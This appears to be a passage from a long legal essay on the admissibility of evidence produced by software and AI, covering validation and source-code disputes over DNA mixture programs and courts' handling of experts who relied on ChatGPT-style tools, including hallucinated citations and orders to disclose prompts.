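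Under section 146 of Australia's Evidence Act 1995, a party relying on a device's output must first give the court reasonable grounds to find that the device, if properly used, ordinarily produces the result claimed. The court then presumes that the device did so on this occasion, unless the opponent brings enough evidence to raise a doubt. Section 147 drops the first step for ordinary business records, but not for documents made for a lawsuit. A company that commissioned a ledger report from an AI agent for its trial would therefore need some basis for saying that the agent ordinarily gets such reports right. The obvious basis would be a test on books with known frauds.

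Section 63 of India's Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence law that took effect in July 2024, requires a certificate for electronic records. It also keeps a condition much like section 69's, that the computer was operating properly or that any fault did not affect the record. The certificate has one part for the party and another for an expert, and it records the file's hash. The hash guards against later tampering, but it would have done little to help the subpostmasters, because an accurate copy of a false Horizon shortfall has a matching hash.

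## Forensic software: validation studies and access to source code

In the United States, the argument over whether to trust a program's conclusions has mostly been about DNA software, which prosecutors use on samples that human analysts find too muddled to interpret. By the time of a federal appeal decided in March 2026, judges had admitted one such program, TrueAllele, in 37 cases. Defendants have mainly disputed whether tests on known samples show that a program works and whether their own experts may examine its source code.

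### From a mixed sample to a number

A forensic DNA profile covers a standard set of locations on the genome where people differ in how many times a short stretch of DNA repeats. A person normally has two versions, or alleles, at each location, one from each parent. Analysts label alleles by the number of repeats, so a person with one allele of 12 repeats and one of 15 is recorded as 12,15 at that location. An instrument shows the alleles in a sample as peaks on a chart, and a taller peak generally means more DNA.

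One person's DNA produces at most two real peaks at a location. If several people have touched a gun, it may be unclear which peaks belong together, or even how many people contributed DNA. Very small samples are even harder to interpret because an allele may not show up, a stray fragment may add one, and the copying process leaves small false peaks beside the real ones. Laboratories have traditionally ignored peaks below a set height, which removes some noise but also some real data.

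TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, developed at a New Zealand government institute, both analyze such mixtures statistically. An analyst enters the data and the assumed number of contributors. The program tries very many combinations of profiles and gives more weight to those that better explain the peaks. It then calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing these peaks if the suspect contributed, divided by their probability if an unrelated person contributed instead. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not.

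Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A mixture from a victim and one unknown person has peaks at 12, 13 and 15. The victim is a 12,13, so the unknown person must have supplied the 15. If no alleles are missing, there are three possibilities:

| Unknown person's alleles | Weight, based on peak heights | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 12,15 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 13,15 | 0.3 | 6% |
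| 15,15 | 0.1 | 1% |

The suspect's genotype is 12,15, so the numerator of the ratio is 0.6. The denominator averages the weights over everyone else who might have left the DNA, which gives (0.6 × 0.04) + (0.3 × 0.06) + (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.043. Dividing 0.6 by 0.043 gives a likelihood ratio of about 14.

Ratios from independent locations multiply. Ten locations like this one would give about 280 billion, which is how a few skin cells can produce such enormous figures. Multiplying also magnifies small differences in how a program interprets the peaks. If the program had assigned 0.3 to the 12,15 and 0.6 to the 13,15, the ratio at one location would be about 6, and ten locations would give about 74 million. That is still strong evidence, but almost 4,000 times weaker.

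A likelihood ratio of 1,000 multiplies the odds that the suspect left the DNA by 1,000, so the resulting odds are 1,000 to 1 only if they were even before the test. Suppose that, before the test, the suspect and 100,000 other people were equally likely to have left it. The odds that the suspect left it start at 1 to 100,000, and the ratio raises them to 1 to 100, which leaves about a 99% chance that the DNA came from somebody else.

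Judges also make this mistake. In *People v Wakefield*, a New York murder case, DiFiore (2022) reported that TrueAllele had found the defendant 5.88 billion times more probable as a contributor than an unrelated person. That is a claim about who left the DNA, which requires considering the other evidence. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, a gun case, Sutton (2021) correctly wrote that the DNA profile was 49 million times more likely if the defendant was a donor than if he was not.

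Even a correct ratio does not show how the DNA got on the gun. Police had found the gun in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. Sutton pointed out that the two men might have shaken hands before the roommate touched the gun.

### Tests on known mixtures

To validate one of these programs, a laboratory mixes DNA from known people and runs the program on the mixture. The program should return high ratios for the people whose DNA is in the mixture and low ratios for everyone else. A high ratio for someone whose DNA is not in the mixture is a false inclusion, the error most likely to lead to an innocent person's conviction.

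*Gissantaner* was largely a dispute about whether such tests had covered samples like the one from the gun. An analyst determined that the sample contained DNA from three people. STRmix matched Gissantaner to the smallest contributor, who by its estimate had left 7% of the DNA, or about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), the amount in eight or nine cells. The trial judge excluded the result, mainly because the Michigan State Police laboratory had not shown that it had validated STRmix on such small contributions.

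The federal appeals court reversed. Sutton relied on a peer-reviewed study of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture, in which STRmix wrongly favored inclusion about 1% of the time, mostly with low ratios. The laboratory had also run its own tests, including one where a contributor supplied only 4% of the DNA and another where a contributor supplied only 26 picograms.

The laboratory had presented these tests badly. Its summary left out the mixtures most like the one from the gun, and its supplementary data left out their likelihood ratios and false-positive rates. Sutton thought the defense could raise those gaps in cross-examination. That view is harder to reconcile with the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, but Sutton had also found that the laboratory applied STRmix reliably.

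Sutton's other argument is weaker. The trial judge had accepted STRmix's estimate that the smallest contributor left 7% of the DNA, and Sutton found it puzzling that the judge then doubted the program's match at that level. But a program could be good at estimating how much DNA each person left and still be poor at working out whose DNA it was.

The 1% figure is also of limited use in judging a ratio of 49 million. If a program's statistical model is right, people who are not in a mixture should get a ratio of 1,000 or more at most once in 1,000 comparisons on average. A study with 300,000 comparisons is large enough to check that rate, but too small to check directly whether false ratios of 49 million are as rare as they should be. None would be expected in that many comparisons, so a court has to trust the model for very high ratios.

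The problem is more obvious in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026), the most recent of these appeals. Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag with Anderson's ID. The state laboratory could not determine whether his DNA was on it, but TrueAllele returned a ratio of 11.5 trillion. The government's expert, the founder of Cybergenetics, cited a 2014 study with a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, he estimated an error rate of about one in 146 trillion.

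Nobody has run enough tests to count errors as rare as one in 146 trillion, so the estimate must come from a calculation. Anderson argued that it left out mistakes by the people operating the software and faults in the code. His objection has merit, since people make mistakes far more often than that. Bove nonetheless held that general speculation about mistakes did not make the method unreliable, and that the defense could have run tests to look for them.

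Courts also disagree about how much it matters who did the testing. The government in *Anderson* identified 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Eight were peer-reviewed, and the company's founder had helped write seven of those. Bove treated the founder's involvement as a matter for cross-examination because the reviewers were anonymous and independent. A White House science advisory council said in 2016 that groups other than a method's developers must also evaluate it. DiFiore counted four studies of TrueAllele that laboratories had carried out independently, two of them by the New York State Police.

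Even a well-validated program can fail on a sample outside the tested range. In *United States v. Ortiz*, an analyst told STRmix to assume five contributors. Nobody had validated the program for six or more. According to Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping Trial*, a defense expert gave good reason to think there were at least six, and the court excluded the result. This objection is more promising than a general attack on the software because it identifies a specific difference between the tests and the case.

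### When two programs disagree

If two programs analyze the same sample, a large difference between their results may reveal a problem that neither developer's tests caught. In *Anderson*, Cybergenetics ran the data through five unaffiliated programs and got likelihood ratios similar to TrueAllele's. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, reports that STRmix and the open-source program EuroForMix generally agreed within a factor of ten on mixtures. On DNA from a single person, their ratios matched to four significant figures.

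STRmix and TrueAllele can give widely different results when there is very little DNA. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) examines a federal case in which results from both programs favored the conclusion that the defendant had not contributed. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 for that conclusion, while TrueAllele gave ratios between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the comparison population.

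The two programs' results favored the same side, but their estimates of the strength of the evidence differed by a factor of at least 50,000. Thompson concluded that such results rest on a "lattice of contestable assumptions" and called for validation on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

Cybergenetics, the developer, replied in *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case* that the programs had received different amounts of data. TrueAllele could use all the peaks, while STRmix applied height thresholds that left some out. A Cybergenetics poster adds that STRmix's results also pointed more strongly toward exclusion when it received more of the peaks.

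This may well explain the gap, but it doesn't remove Thompson's concern. Deciding which peaks to count is part of interpreting a sample, and a court that had seen only one report would not have known how much the result depended on that decision. Similar results from several programs are reassuring, but programs that share a mistaken assumption could all be wrong.

*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) is a review of the field by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. NIST published a draft in June 2021, received 63 sets of comments totaling almost 450 pages (NIST, 2024), and released the final version in December 2024.

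Earlier that year, a federal appeals court had relied on the draft in *United States v. Russell*, a STRmix case in which the trial judge had held no reliability hearing. The draft had expressed concern about a lack of "established and accepted criteria" for complex mixtures with little DNA. The final version dropped that statement, as Bove noted, but kept a warning that too little data is public for outsiders to assess these programs independently. Bove considered peer review and general acceptance enough without an outside assessment, though someone deciding how much to believe a particular ratio might still want one.

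### Who gets to see the code

*Wakefield* shows why a defendant might want to examine a program's source code. In 2010, police found a man strangled with a guitar amplifier cord. The state laboratory could use only four of 15 locations in the DNA from the back of the victim's collar, and reported a statistic of 1 in 1,088. It did not calculate a statistic for John Wakefield's possible DNA on the cord. TrueAllele used the low peaks that the laboratory had ignored and returned a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion for the collar and 5.88 billion for the cord.

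New York's highest court upheld the denial of Wakefield's request for TrueAllele's source code, along with the finding that scientists in the field generally accepted the software. DiFiore considered general acceptance a separate question from whether the code worked as its developer intended. The court also rejected the argument that the code was a witness whom Wakefield had a right to confront, because nobody can cross-examine source code. Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics and developed TrueAllele, had testified and answered questions.

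The ruling depended partly on how the defense lawyers handled the case. They requested the code from prosecutors, who did not have it, and never followed up with a motion explaining to the judge why they needed it. They also called no expert at the hearing on TrueAllele. New York Appellate Digest (2022) notes that the court left open whether a later defendant could obtain the code under a protective order, which would limit who could see it and how they could use it.

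Judge Rivera agreed that the conviction should stand because the other evidence was overwhelming, but thought the trial court should not have admitted the TrueAllele results. Rivera also noted that TrueAllele had gone through 25 versions since 1999, and that Perlin testified that the developers had "made no effort to preserve" the earlier ones. Reading the current code might therefore not help someone whose conviction relied on an old version.

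A New Jersey appeals court had already gone the other way in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). TrueAllele had linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask after a shooting that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. The court ordered prosecutors to produce the source code and related records, including bug reports and change logs, under a protective order. A defendant must first show a particular need, and the judge considers:

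- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert
- how specifically the defendant identifies the material
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
- anything else relevant to the particular case

The prosecution had been willing to show Pickett's expert the code, but on terms that made a serious review almost impossible. The expert would have had to work under supervision and take notes by hand. Any breach, even a negligent one, would have carried automatic liability of $1 million, and the defense would have needed $3 million in insurance. Perlin himself estimated that reading all 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour, would take about eight and a half years. Nathaniel Adams, the defense's software expert, wanted to run the code as well as read it.

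Perlin defended keeping TrueAllele's source code secret on commercial grounds. At least ten other groups had developed similar software, and a competitor could profit from seeing the code. Cybergenetics had already published its methods and let people test the program, and Perlin believed those tests, rather than the code, showed whether it was reliable.

The court accepted that the code was a trade secret but did not accept that this justified withholding it. Companies routinely hand over source code under protective orders in patent and other commercial lawsuits. A model order used by the federal court for Northern California, which hears some of the world's most valuable patent cases, lets experts print parts of the code and imposes no automatic financial penalty. It is hard to see why a murder defendant should get less access than a company suing a competitor. Strict limits on copying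 and a ban on reviewers who work for competitors would address most of the commercial risk.

Bove refused access in *Anderson* for a different reason, reasoning that the rules on expert evidence are not a tool for obtaining documents and that the defense already had plenty to test. It had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, use of a computer running TrueAllele, and about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory. This is a stronger argument than secrecy alone, because a defendant with that much material can look for wrong answers without reading the code.

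The two courts also disagreed about which scientists' acceptance counts. The New Jersey judges included computer scientists because part of the question was whether the code correctly carried out the method. Bove counted only specialists in forensic DNA, out of concern that including computer scientists would leave no obvious limit, since nearly every science now uses software. That concern is reasonable, but a DNA specialist who has not seen the code can judge it only from its results.

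Anderson's lawyers cited an average of six errors per thousand lines of code, which would mean about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele, but they could not connect any error to the result in his case. Finding such an error would be difficult without the source code, though one of their experts had already seen some of it in another case, *United States v. Ellis*. Matthews (2022), in *Litigating DNA Software Panel*, describes *Ellis* as the first federal case to order disclosure of TrueAllele's source code.

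*Ellis* ended in a guilty plea. The expert had wanted more access in that case than he got, and at Anderson's hearing he identified no specific fault. A protective order from *Ellis* bound him, and Anderson never asked that court to relax it. That weakens Anderson's complaint, but it also shows that protective orders can keep what an expert learns in one case from helping the next defendant.

Access can improve during a case. *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (The Markup, March 2021) reported on a review of TrueAllele in which the reviewers started with pen and paper and later won an electronic copy that they could run.

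### What reviewers found

The best evidence that reading the source code is worthwhile comes from New York City. Employees of the city's crime laboratory invented the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and hired consultants to program it. The laboratory estimated that it used FST in about 1,350 cases between 2011 and the start of 2017. For years, the laboratory successfully opposed requests to see the code.

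That changed with *United States v. Johnson*, a gun case in which FST had returned a ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for another. In July 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni found the source code relevant, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, and let the defense examine it under a protective order. She lifted the order in October 2017 at the request of the news organization ProPublica, which published the code.

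Adams, who reviewed the code for Johnson, found a function that discarded data under certain circumstances. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* reports that the function contradicted the method the laboratory had described in testimony and peer-reviewed articles, and that outsiders had not known it existed. The New Jersey Appellate Division explained that FST could drop entire locations from its calculation without notifying the user. In a published excerpt of the code, this happened when the total allele frequency exceeded 0.97. Critics said that dropping the data tended to overstate the evidence against defendants.

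Soon after the laboratory started using FST in 2011, it found a mathematical fault that could skew results, took the program offline and had parts of it rewritten. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reported that the laboratory then ran a "performance check" but not another full validation study, and did not tell the state commission that oversaw the laboratory. Defense lawyers suspected that the rewrite had introduced the function Adams found. If so, the original validation study could not have tested it.

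The laboratory called Adams's criticisms cosmetic and continued to defend FST's results. The discovery shows that a program can pass validation and survive challenges in court yet behave in ways that its published description leaves out. It does not establish how many of FST's results were wrong.

In a brief in *Pickett*, the computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews said that reviewers had found at least 13 coding faults in STRmix. One fault had affected 60 criminal cases, 24 of which needed new likelihood ratios. The New Jersey judges cited STRmix to show why courts should allow access to source code, but they also acknowledged that testing had caught the errors first. STRmix's developers disputed the court's account in a response published two weeks after the ruling (STRmix, 2021).

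If testing did come first, those faults support testing more than code review. But they give little support for relying on developers' validation alone, since one of them had been in the program for nearly three years while laboratories used it. Adams reviewed STRmix's code in 2015 and said he found other potential problems that he could not have discovered any other way.

### Why neither check can replace the other

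Validation tests directly whether the program gives the right answer, which is what matters to a court. Reading the code may turn up hundreds of untidy passages that have no effect on any result. It also can't establish that a statistical model is suitable for an old, damaged sample containing DNA from four people, because that requires tests on samples of the same kind.

A validation study of this software cannot check a likelihood ratio against a true value, because no true value exists. A breathalyzer reading, by contrast, can be checked with a blood test. The laboratory knows who contributed to its test mixture, so it can check whether the ratio correctly supports or opposes a person being a contributor, and it can count how often non-contributors get high ratios. It usually cannot tell whether a particular ratio should have been 10 million or 10 billion.

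Tests can also miss faults that appear only with unusual inputs, and their results may not apply once the program changes. In *Pickett*, the nonprofit Upturn argued that the version of TrueAllele used in the case was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited. A court should therefore ask which version the tests covered and what has changed since.

Code review and testing are most useful together. An expert who sees in the code that a program drops data above some threshold can create mixtures that cross it and measure how much the ratios change. The expert may never think to try those mixtures without reading the code, and may be unable to tell whether the dropped data matters without running the program. *Pickett* provides for both, while the disclosures in *Anderson* allowed extensive testing but gave the experts no code to guide it.

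An AI agent that checks ledgers for fraud would be harder to examine by reading its source code. Experts could read the ordinary code that gives the agent its tools and instructions, and might find that it skipped entries below a certain amount. But the language model that flags suspicious entries consists largely of billions of numbers set during training, and reading those would not normally explain why it did not flag a particular invoice. Experts would have to rely much more on testing the model on ledgers with known frauds.

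## Experts who use general-purpose AI

Unlike DNA software, general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT can help with almost any expert's work, from finding articles to writing the report. Often nobody has tested it on the particular task the expert uses it for.

Rule 702 covers expert testimony whatever tools the expert used, so the judge can ask what the AI contributed. If the AI chose which documents the expert read, that choice affects whether the expert had enough facts. If the AI did a calculation or reached a conclusion, that work is part of the expert's method.

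Sometimes an expert uses AI but does not rely on it for his opinion. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an expert finished his report and then asked ChatGPT how best to secure a hammer head to its handle. He was "quite amazed" that it agreed with him. According to the Drug and Device Law Blog, the court let him testify because he had based his opinion on decades of experience.

### Reports that AI wrote

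The expert in *In re Celsius Network* (2023), part of a cryptocurrency lender's bankruptcy, had AI generate a 172-page report within 72 hours. He testified that a comprehensive report by a human would have taken more than 1,000 hours, and he spent longer reading this one than the AI had spent producing it. The court excluded it under Rule 702 for several reasons:

- The expert had not reviewed the sources that the report cited, and did not know what his team had done to review them.
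- No standards controlled how the AI operated.
- The report contained many errors, including duplicated paragraphs.
- It was not the product of reliable or peer-reviewed methods.

The striking speed does not by itself show that the report was wrong. The expert's failure to check the sources would have been a serious problem even if the AI had made no mistakes, because he could not have told the court whether the sources supported the AI's conclusions. A forensic accountant who signed an AI agent's ledger report without tracing its findings back to the entries would have the same problem.

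Defense lawyers writing on the Drug and Device Law Blog think courts pay too much attention to AI's invented citations and too little to who the expert really is. Courts do not let one expert simply repeat another's opinion, and the lawyers see no reason to treat repeating a chatbot's answer differently. They would exclude AI-generated reports unless somebody can validate how the AI itself works, which they believe is impossible for most large language models.

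That requirement seems too strict. Courts have accepted DNA software largely because of validation studies, and a party could test a language model in the same way. The objection is much stronger when nobody has tested the model. In a 2022 ruling about a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, the court rejected an expert's "untested conclusion" that his model suited the case. He had fed data into a set of algorithms, not a chatbot, and clicked "Go".

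### Invented sources

Language models sometimes cite articles that do not exist. Courts have responded to such citations in experts' reports in quite different ways.

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota's attorney general was defending a law against political deepfakes and hired Stanford professor Jeff Hancock to explain their dangers. Hancock's sworn declaration cited two nonexistent articles and gave the wrong authors for a third, because he had used AI and had not checked its citations. The court excluded his testimony and refused to let the state file a corrected version. It did not object to his use of AI itself, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI*.

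The result was similar in *LeDouxx v. Outliers*, decided by a federal court in Tacoma in August 2026. *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations*, on the Washington State Bar Association's blog NWSidebar, reports that the plaintiff's lawyer had helped prepare the expert reports with two AI tools she said she did not understand. The court excluded one expert's opinions because the false citations made those opinions inherently unreliable. The plaintiff then lacked enough evidence for a trial, so the court dismissed her claims.

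A court-appointed special master, retired appeals judge Thomas Vanaskie, was more lenient in September 2025. The case concerned NDMA, a probable carcinogen, in blood-pressure drugs, and a toxicologist's report had miscited or invented ten sources. Vanaskie thought this might justify making the plaintiffs pay some of the defendants' costs and letting the defendants cross-examine the toxicologist about it at trial. But he allowed the testimony because he found the toxicologist's opinions otherwise came from a reliable scientific method.

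The experts' honesty does not explain why the courts ruled differently. Hancock admitted his mistake, and the court still excluded him. The toxicologist, whose report was admitted, first testified under oath in May 2025 that he had reviewed the fake articles, one of which was dated 2027, according to the defendants' brief quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations*.

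A better explanation is who had to judge the expert's credibility. In *Kohls*, the judge was deciding whether to block the law before any trial, so she had to weigh the evidence herself, and she wrote that the fake citations "shattered" Hancock's credibility. Vanaskie expected a jury to make that judgment. The Tacoma court borrowed the "shattered" language from *Kohls*, but it was deciding whether the case needed a trial, and judges are not supposed to weigh credibility at that stage. Its finding that the opinions were unreliable supports its ruling better.

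The outcome should also depend on what the fake sources were for. In *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025), a copyright suit against the AI developer Anthropic, Anthropic's side used the company's chatbot, Claude, to format citations in a declaration. Claude gave a real article the wrong title and authors. A person had found the article and the link worked, so the court struck only the affected paragraph, though it trusted the rest of the declaration less.

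In the blood-pressure case, the plaintiffs said the bad citations mostly supported two pages of background, while the defendants said the toxicologist had taken wording directly from the fake sources and based his opinion about the cause of the illness on them. If the defendants were right, cross-examination was a weak remedy, because the judge must decide whether an opinion rests on enough facts. Vanaskie's ruling has had little further testing because the district judge ruled for the defendants on other grounds and then found their appeal moot. They can raise the issue again if the toxicologist testifies in a related case.

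### The prompts in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*

In these cases, the other side could find the errors by looking up a citation. It is harder to tell whether AI influenced which evidence an expert saw, and the other side may need the prompts (the instructions a user gives the model) to find out.

The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued Shell and others in 2021 over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. It alleges that they failed to prepare the site for rising seas and stronger storms. CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to testify about what Shell's records showed about its understanding of those risks.

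Oreskes's research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, ran Shell's documents through OpenAI's GPT-4o on a private Microsoft cloud server. The model returned lists of document numbers, and Oreskes read those documents rather than everything that Shell had handed over. She testified that she had used "AI as a sieve", and CLF says that AI generated nothing in her report.

Shell asked for the prompts. CLF replied that Oreskes had used only "search terms", which it had already disclosed. *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), by the discovery research company Minerva26, explains why the distinction between prompts and search terms means little with a language model. A keyword search finds documents that contain the words "sea level rise". A user typically instructs a language model to read a document and say whether it discusses sea level rise, and the model can select a document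 that never uses the phrase. The result therefore depends on the instruction as well as the search term. Users also tend to revise their instructions after seeing the results.

CLF could not produce a full record of this process. In August 2025 it told Shell that nobody had stored any "experimental prompts". In December Kaurov declared that he had used prompts and outputs interactively and had not preserved "a complete native prompt/output log", meaning the system's own record of what he sent and what it returned. CLF later said that no log existed in any form.

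On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ruled for Shell in a short entry on the court's docket. CLF had made three arguments, and Farrish rejected all of them:

- **The prompts were outside the scope of discovery.** Farrish held that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery" and that narrowing Shell's documents to a working set was part of it.
- **The parties had agreed to exclude them.** Their 2024 agreement protected experts' notes, drafts and communications, but did not mention AI. Farrish said such an agreement "must be quite clear" before it can block relevant discovery, and calling a prompt a note was not clear enough.
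- **There was nothing left to produce.** Courts usually accept a party's word on this. But Kaurov had used the word "prompt" in his own declaration, which gave Shell an evidence-based reason for doubt.

Farrish ordered CLF to disclose any additional prompts or to state formally, after a diligent search, that there were none, and warned of sanctions if that statement proved untrue. He did not find that more prompts existed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* notes that the order covered prompts and queries, not every output. The order also did not settle whether lawyers' own prompts are privileged or whether Oreskes could testify, according to The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026).

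CLF objected on the day the disclosure was due, and District Judge Vernon Oliver put the order on hold on June 3. CLF argued that Shell had asked for the prompts only in emails and letters, not through formal discovery requests, and that the one precedent Farrish cited was not about experts. Shell replied that AI deserves no "special, unwritten discovery rules", according to eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay* (2026).

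Oliver rejected every objection in November 2026. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), he added that prompts used to choose an expert's documents are part of "the basis" for her opinions. This goes further than Farrish's reasoning, because federal rules require an expert's report to state the basis for the expert's opinions even if nobody asks. CLF has until December 18 to comply.

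Oreskes could not tell what the filter left out by reading the documents it selected. This weakens CLF's best argument, which is that the filter hardly matters because she formed her opinions by reading the documents herself. If Kaurov had asked the model for documents in which Shell acknowledged a flood risk, for example, the working set might omit memos in which Shell's engineers doubted that risk. Shell could search its own files for such memos, but it would need the prompts to show that the instructions had caused the omission.

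Before Oliver ruled, Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) said Farrish's order had little precedent and warned of demands for every chat log and discarded attempt. Oliver's ruling makes the order more persuasive, but judges elsewhere need not follow it. Disclosure could be a real burden for an expert who tries hundreds of prompts, though the burden is fairly small if the system saves them automatically.

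### A jury sees the prompts

In 2020 a gas leak at Watson Grinding, a factory in Houston, caused an explosion that killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Homeowners sued 3M, alleging among other things that it had not properly serviced the factory's gas detectors. 3M hired an expert to defend its conduct.

According to Irish Legal News, the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed that a document called a "Citation Overlay" looked AI-generated and asked for the expert's prompts. His deposition, the questioning under oath before trial, stopped for three hours while he gathered his ChatGPT logs, which ran to about 350 pages. 404 Media's *'Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault'* reported that he had asked for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion". He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

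Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) says 3M tried to disqualify an expert witness, but the plaintiffs called him to the stand. He admitted that ChatGPT had created most of his report but maintained he was still a qualified expert. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

The jury also heard other evidence about the explosion, so the verdict doesn't show how much the prompts mattered. But the prompts clearly gave the plaintiffs useful evidence that a polished report would not have revealed. The expert's request for 0% fault suggested that he had chosen his conclusion before doing the analysis, and his question about the equipment cast doubt on his expertise.

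It is less clear how much of such a conversation a federal court would order an expert to hand over. Federal rules protect drafts of an expert's report, and a chat used to generate and revise a report may contain many. The Connecticut ruling does not settle the question because it concerned prompts used to search documents.

### AI as the grader

An expert may also use a language model as a measuring instrument. In a San Francisco copyright case, authors are suing the AI companies Databricks and MosaicML over the use of their books to train models. The plaintiffs' expert used a language model to help test whether one of the companies' models had memorized the plaintiffs' works and styles.

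In the technique known as LLM-as-judge, a researcher typically gives one model the output of another and asks it to score the output against written criteria. The grading model can score far more text than a person could read, but its scores may depend on how the researcher words the criteria, and it may make mistakes.

Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026) reports that Databricks and MosaicML argued that prompting ChatGPT and "parroting" its answers does not make someone an expert. The authors suing them replied in August that their expert knows how language models are trained and used, and that he easily meets the standard for admissibility. No ruling on his testimony had appeared by early December. The court has moved the hearing on whether the case needs a trial from October 30 to December 18, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors'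 Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

Knowing how language models work helps qualify the expert, but it does not show that the model's grades are right. Ideally, people would grade a sample of the same passages without seeing the model's scores, and the expert would report how often the two sets of grades agreed. If they agreed closely, the complaint that the expert is merely parroting the model would be much weaker, because experts routinely report readings from tested instruments.

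### What a careful expert keeps

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court rejected damages figures from an expert who had checked them with Microsoft's chatbot and could not recall what he had asked it. A careful expert should now expect the other side to ask, and should keep:

- the name and version of the AI tool, its settings, and who used it and when
- every prompt in full, including the instructions around a search term and the attempts that the expert abandoned
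- the documents or data that the tool received, and everything it returned
- notes on which results the expert checked, how, and what errors turned up

The expert should save these records during the work, because the provider may delete its copies. Microsoft's service, for example, may keep prompts and outputs only temporarily, to check for abuse. In Minerva26's view, a party in CLF's position must ask the provider what it still holds before claiming that no records exist, and may face sanctions for lost data if the provider has kept nothing.

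Lawyers can reduce the burden by agreeing at the outset which AI records experts must exchange. After the Connecticut ruling, an agreement that protects only "notes" or "drafts" may not cover prompts, so the agreement should name prompts explicitly.

Good records can help the expert too. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) suggests that disciplined prompts may make the expert's work more credible. A log that shows neutral questions and a search for contrary evidence would help rebut the suspicion that the expert worked backward from the client's preferred conclusion.

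A forensic accountant who adopted the ledger report would need the AI agent's record of its choices as well as what a person typed. The company might have given the agent a one-sentence instruction and left every later choice to it. Those choices narrowed the evidence much as Kaurov's prompts did.

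## Machine output offered without an expert

When an expert has used AI, the other side can ask for the prompts, question the expert under oath and ask the judge to exclude the testimony under Rule 702. A party can avoid most of this scrutiny by offering the output without an expert, either as a printout or through a police officer or office manager who ran the program and can repeat its answer. No American rule clearly requires that party to show that the program tends to get such answers right.

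The hearsay rule and the constitutional right to confront witnesses do not reliably keep out machine output offered without an expert, because courts have read both as applying only to statements made by people.

### Why software escapes the hearsay rule

Under the federal rules, only a person can make a "statement", and only a statement can be hearsay. In the leading case, *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), border agents had arrested a man who said he was still on the Mexican side. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack at the GPS coordinates an agent had recorded. The tack put the arrest in the United States.

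The federal appeals court for the western states agreed that the tack and its label amounted to a claim that those coordinates were at that spot. But the program had placed the tack automatically, so no person had made the claim and it was not hearsay. It would have been hearsay if an agent had placed the tack by hand. The court knew that machines malfunction and that people tamper with them, but thought the authentication rules would deal with those problems. Those rules set a low standard, and in the case of the AirTag in the missing mail, a witness who did not know how the device worked could vouch for it.

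State law can lead to the same result. Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts* explains that California's hearsay rule covers only statements made by a person, so it often doesn't apply to machine output.

This makes sense for a map program, since cross-examining it would achieve little, but it produces odd results with AI. If an officer testifies that a colleague watched a video and recognized the defendant, the defense can object that this is hearsay and insist that the colleague testify. The same objection may fail if the officer testifies that a chatbot recognized the defendant.

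### The right to confront witnesses

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Since 2004 the Supreme Court has read it to bar prosecutors from using a "testimonial" statement by someone who doesn't testify at trial, unless that person is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. A statement is testimonial, roughly, if it was made to serve as evidence.

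In *United States v. Washington* (2007), technicians ran a driver's blood through laboratory instruments that detected alcohol and the drug PCP. Prosecutors called only the laboratory's director, who interpreted the data. A federal appeals court held, over one dissent, that the raw data came from the machines, so the technicians had made no statement about the blood for the driver to confront. In *Wakefield*, New York's highest court reasoned similarly when it refused to treat TrueAllele's source code as a witness.

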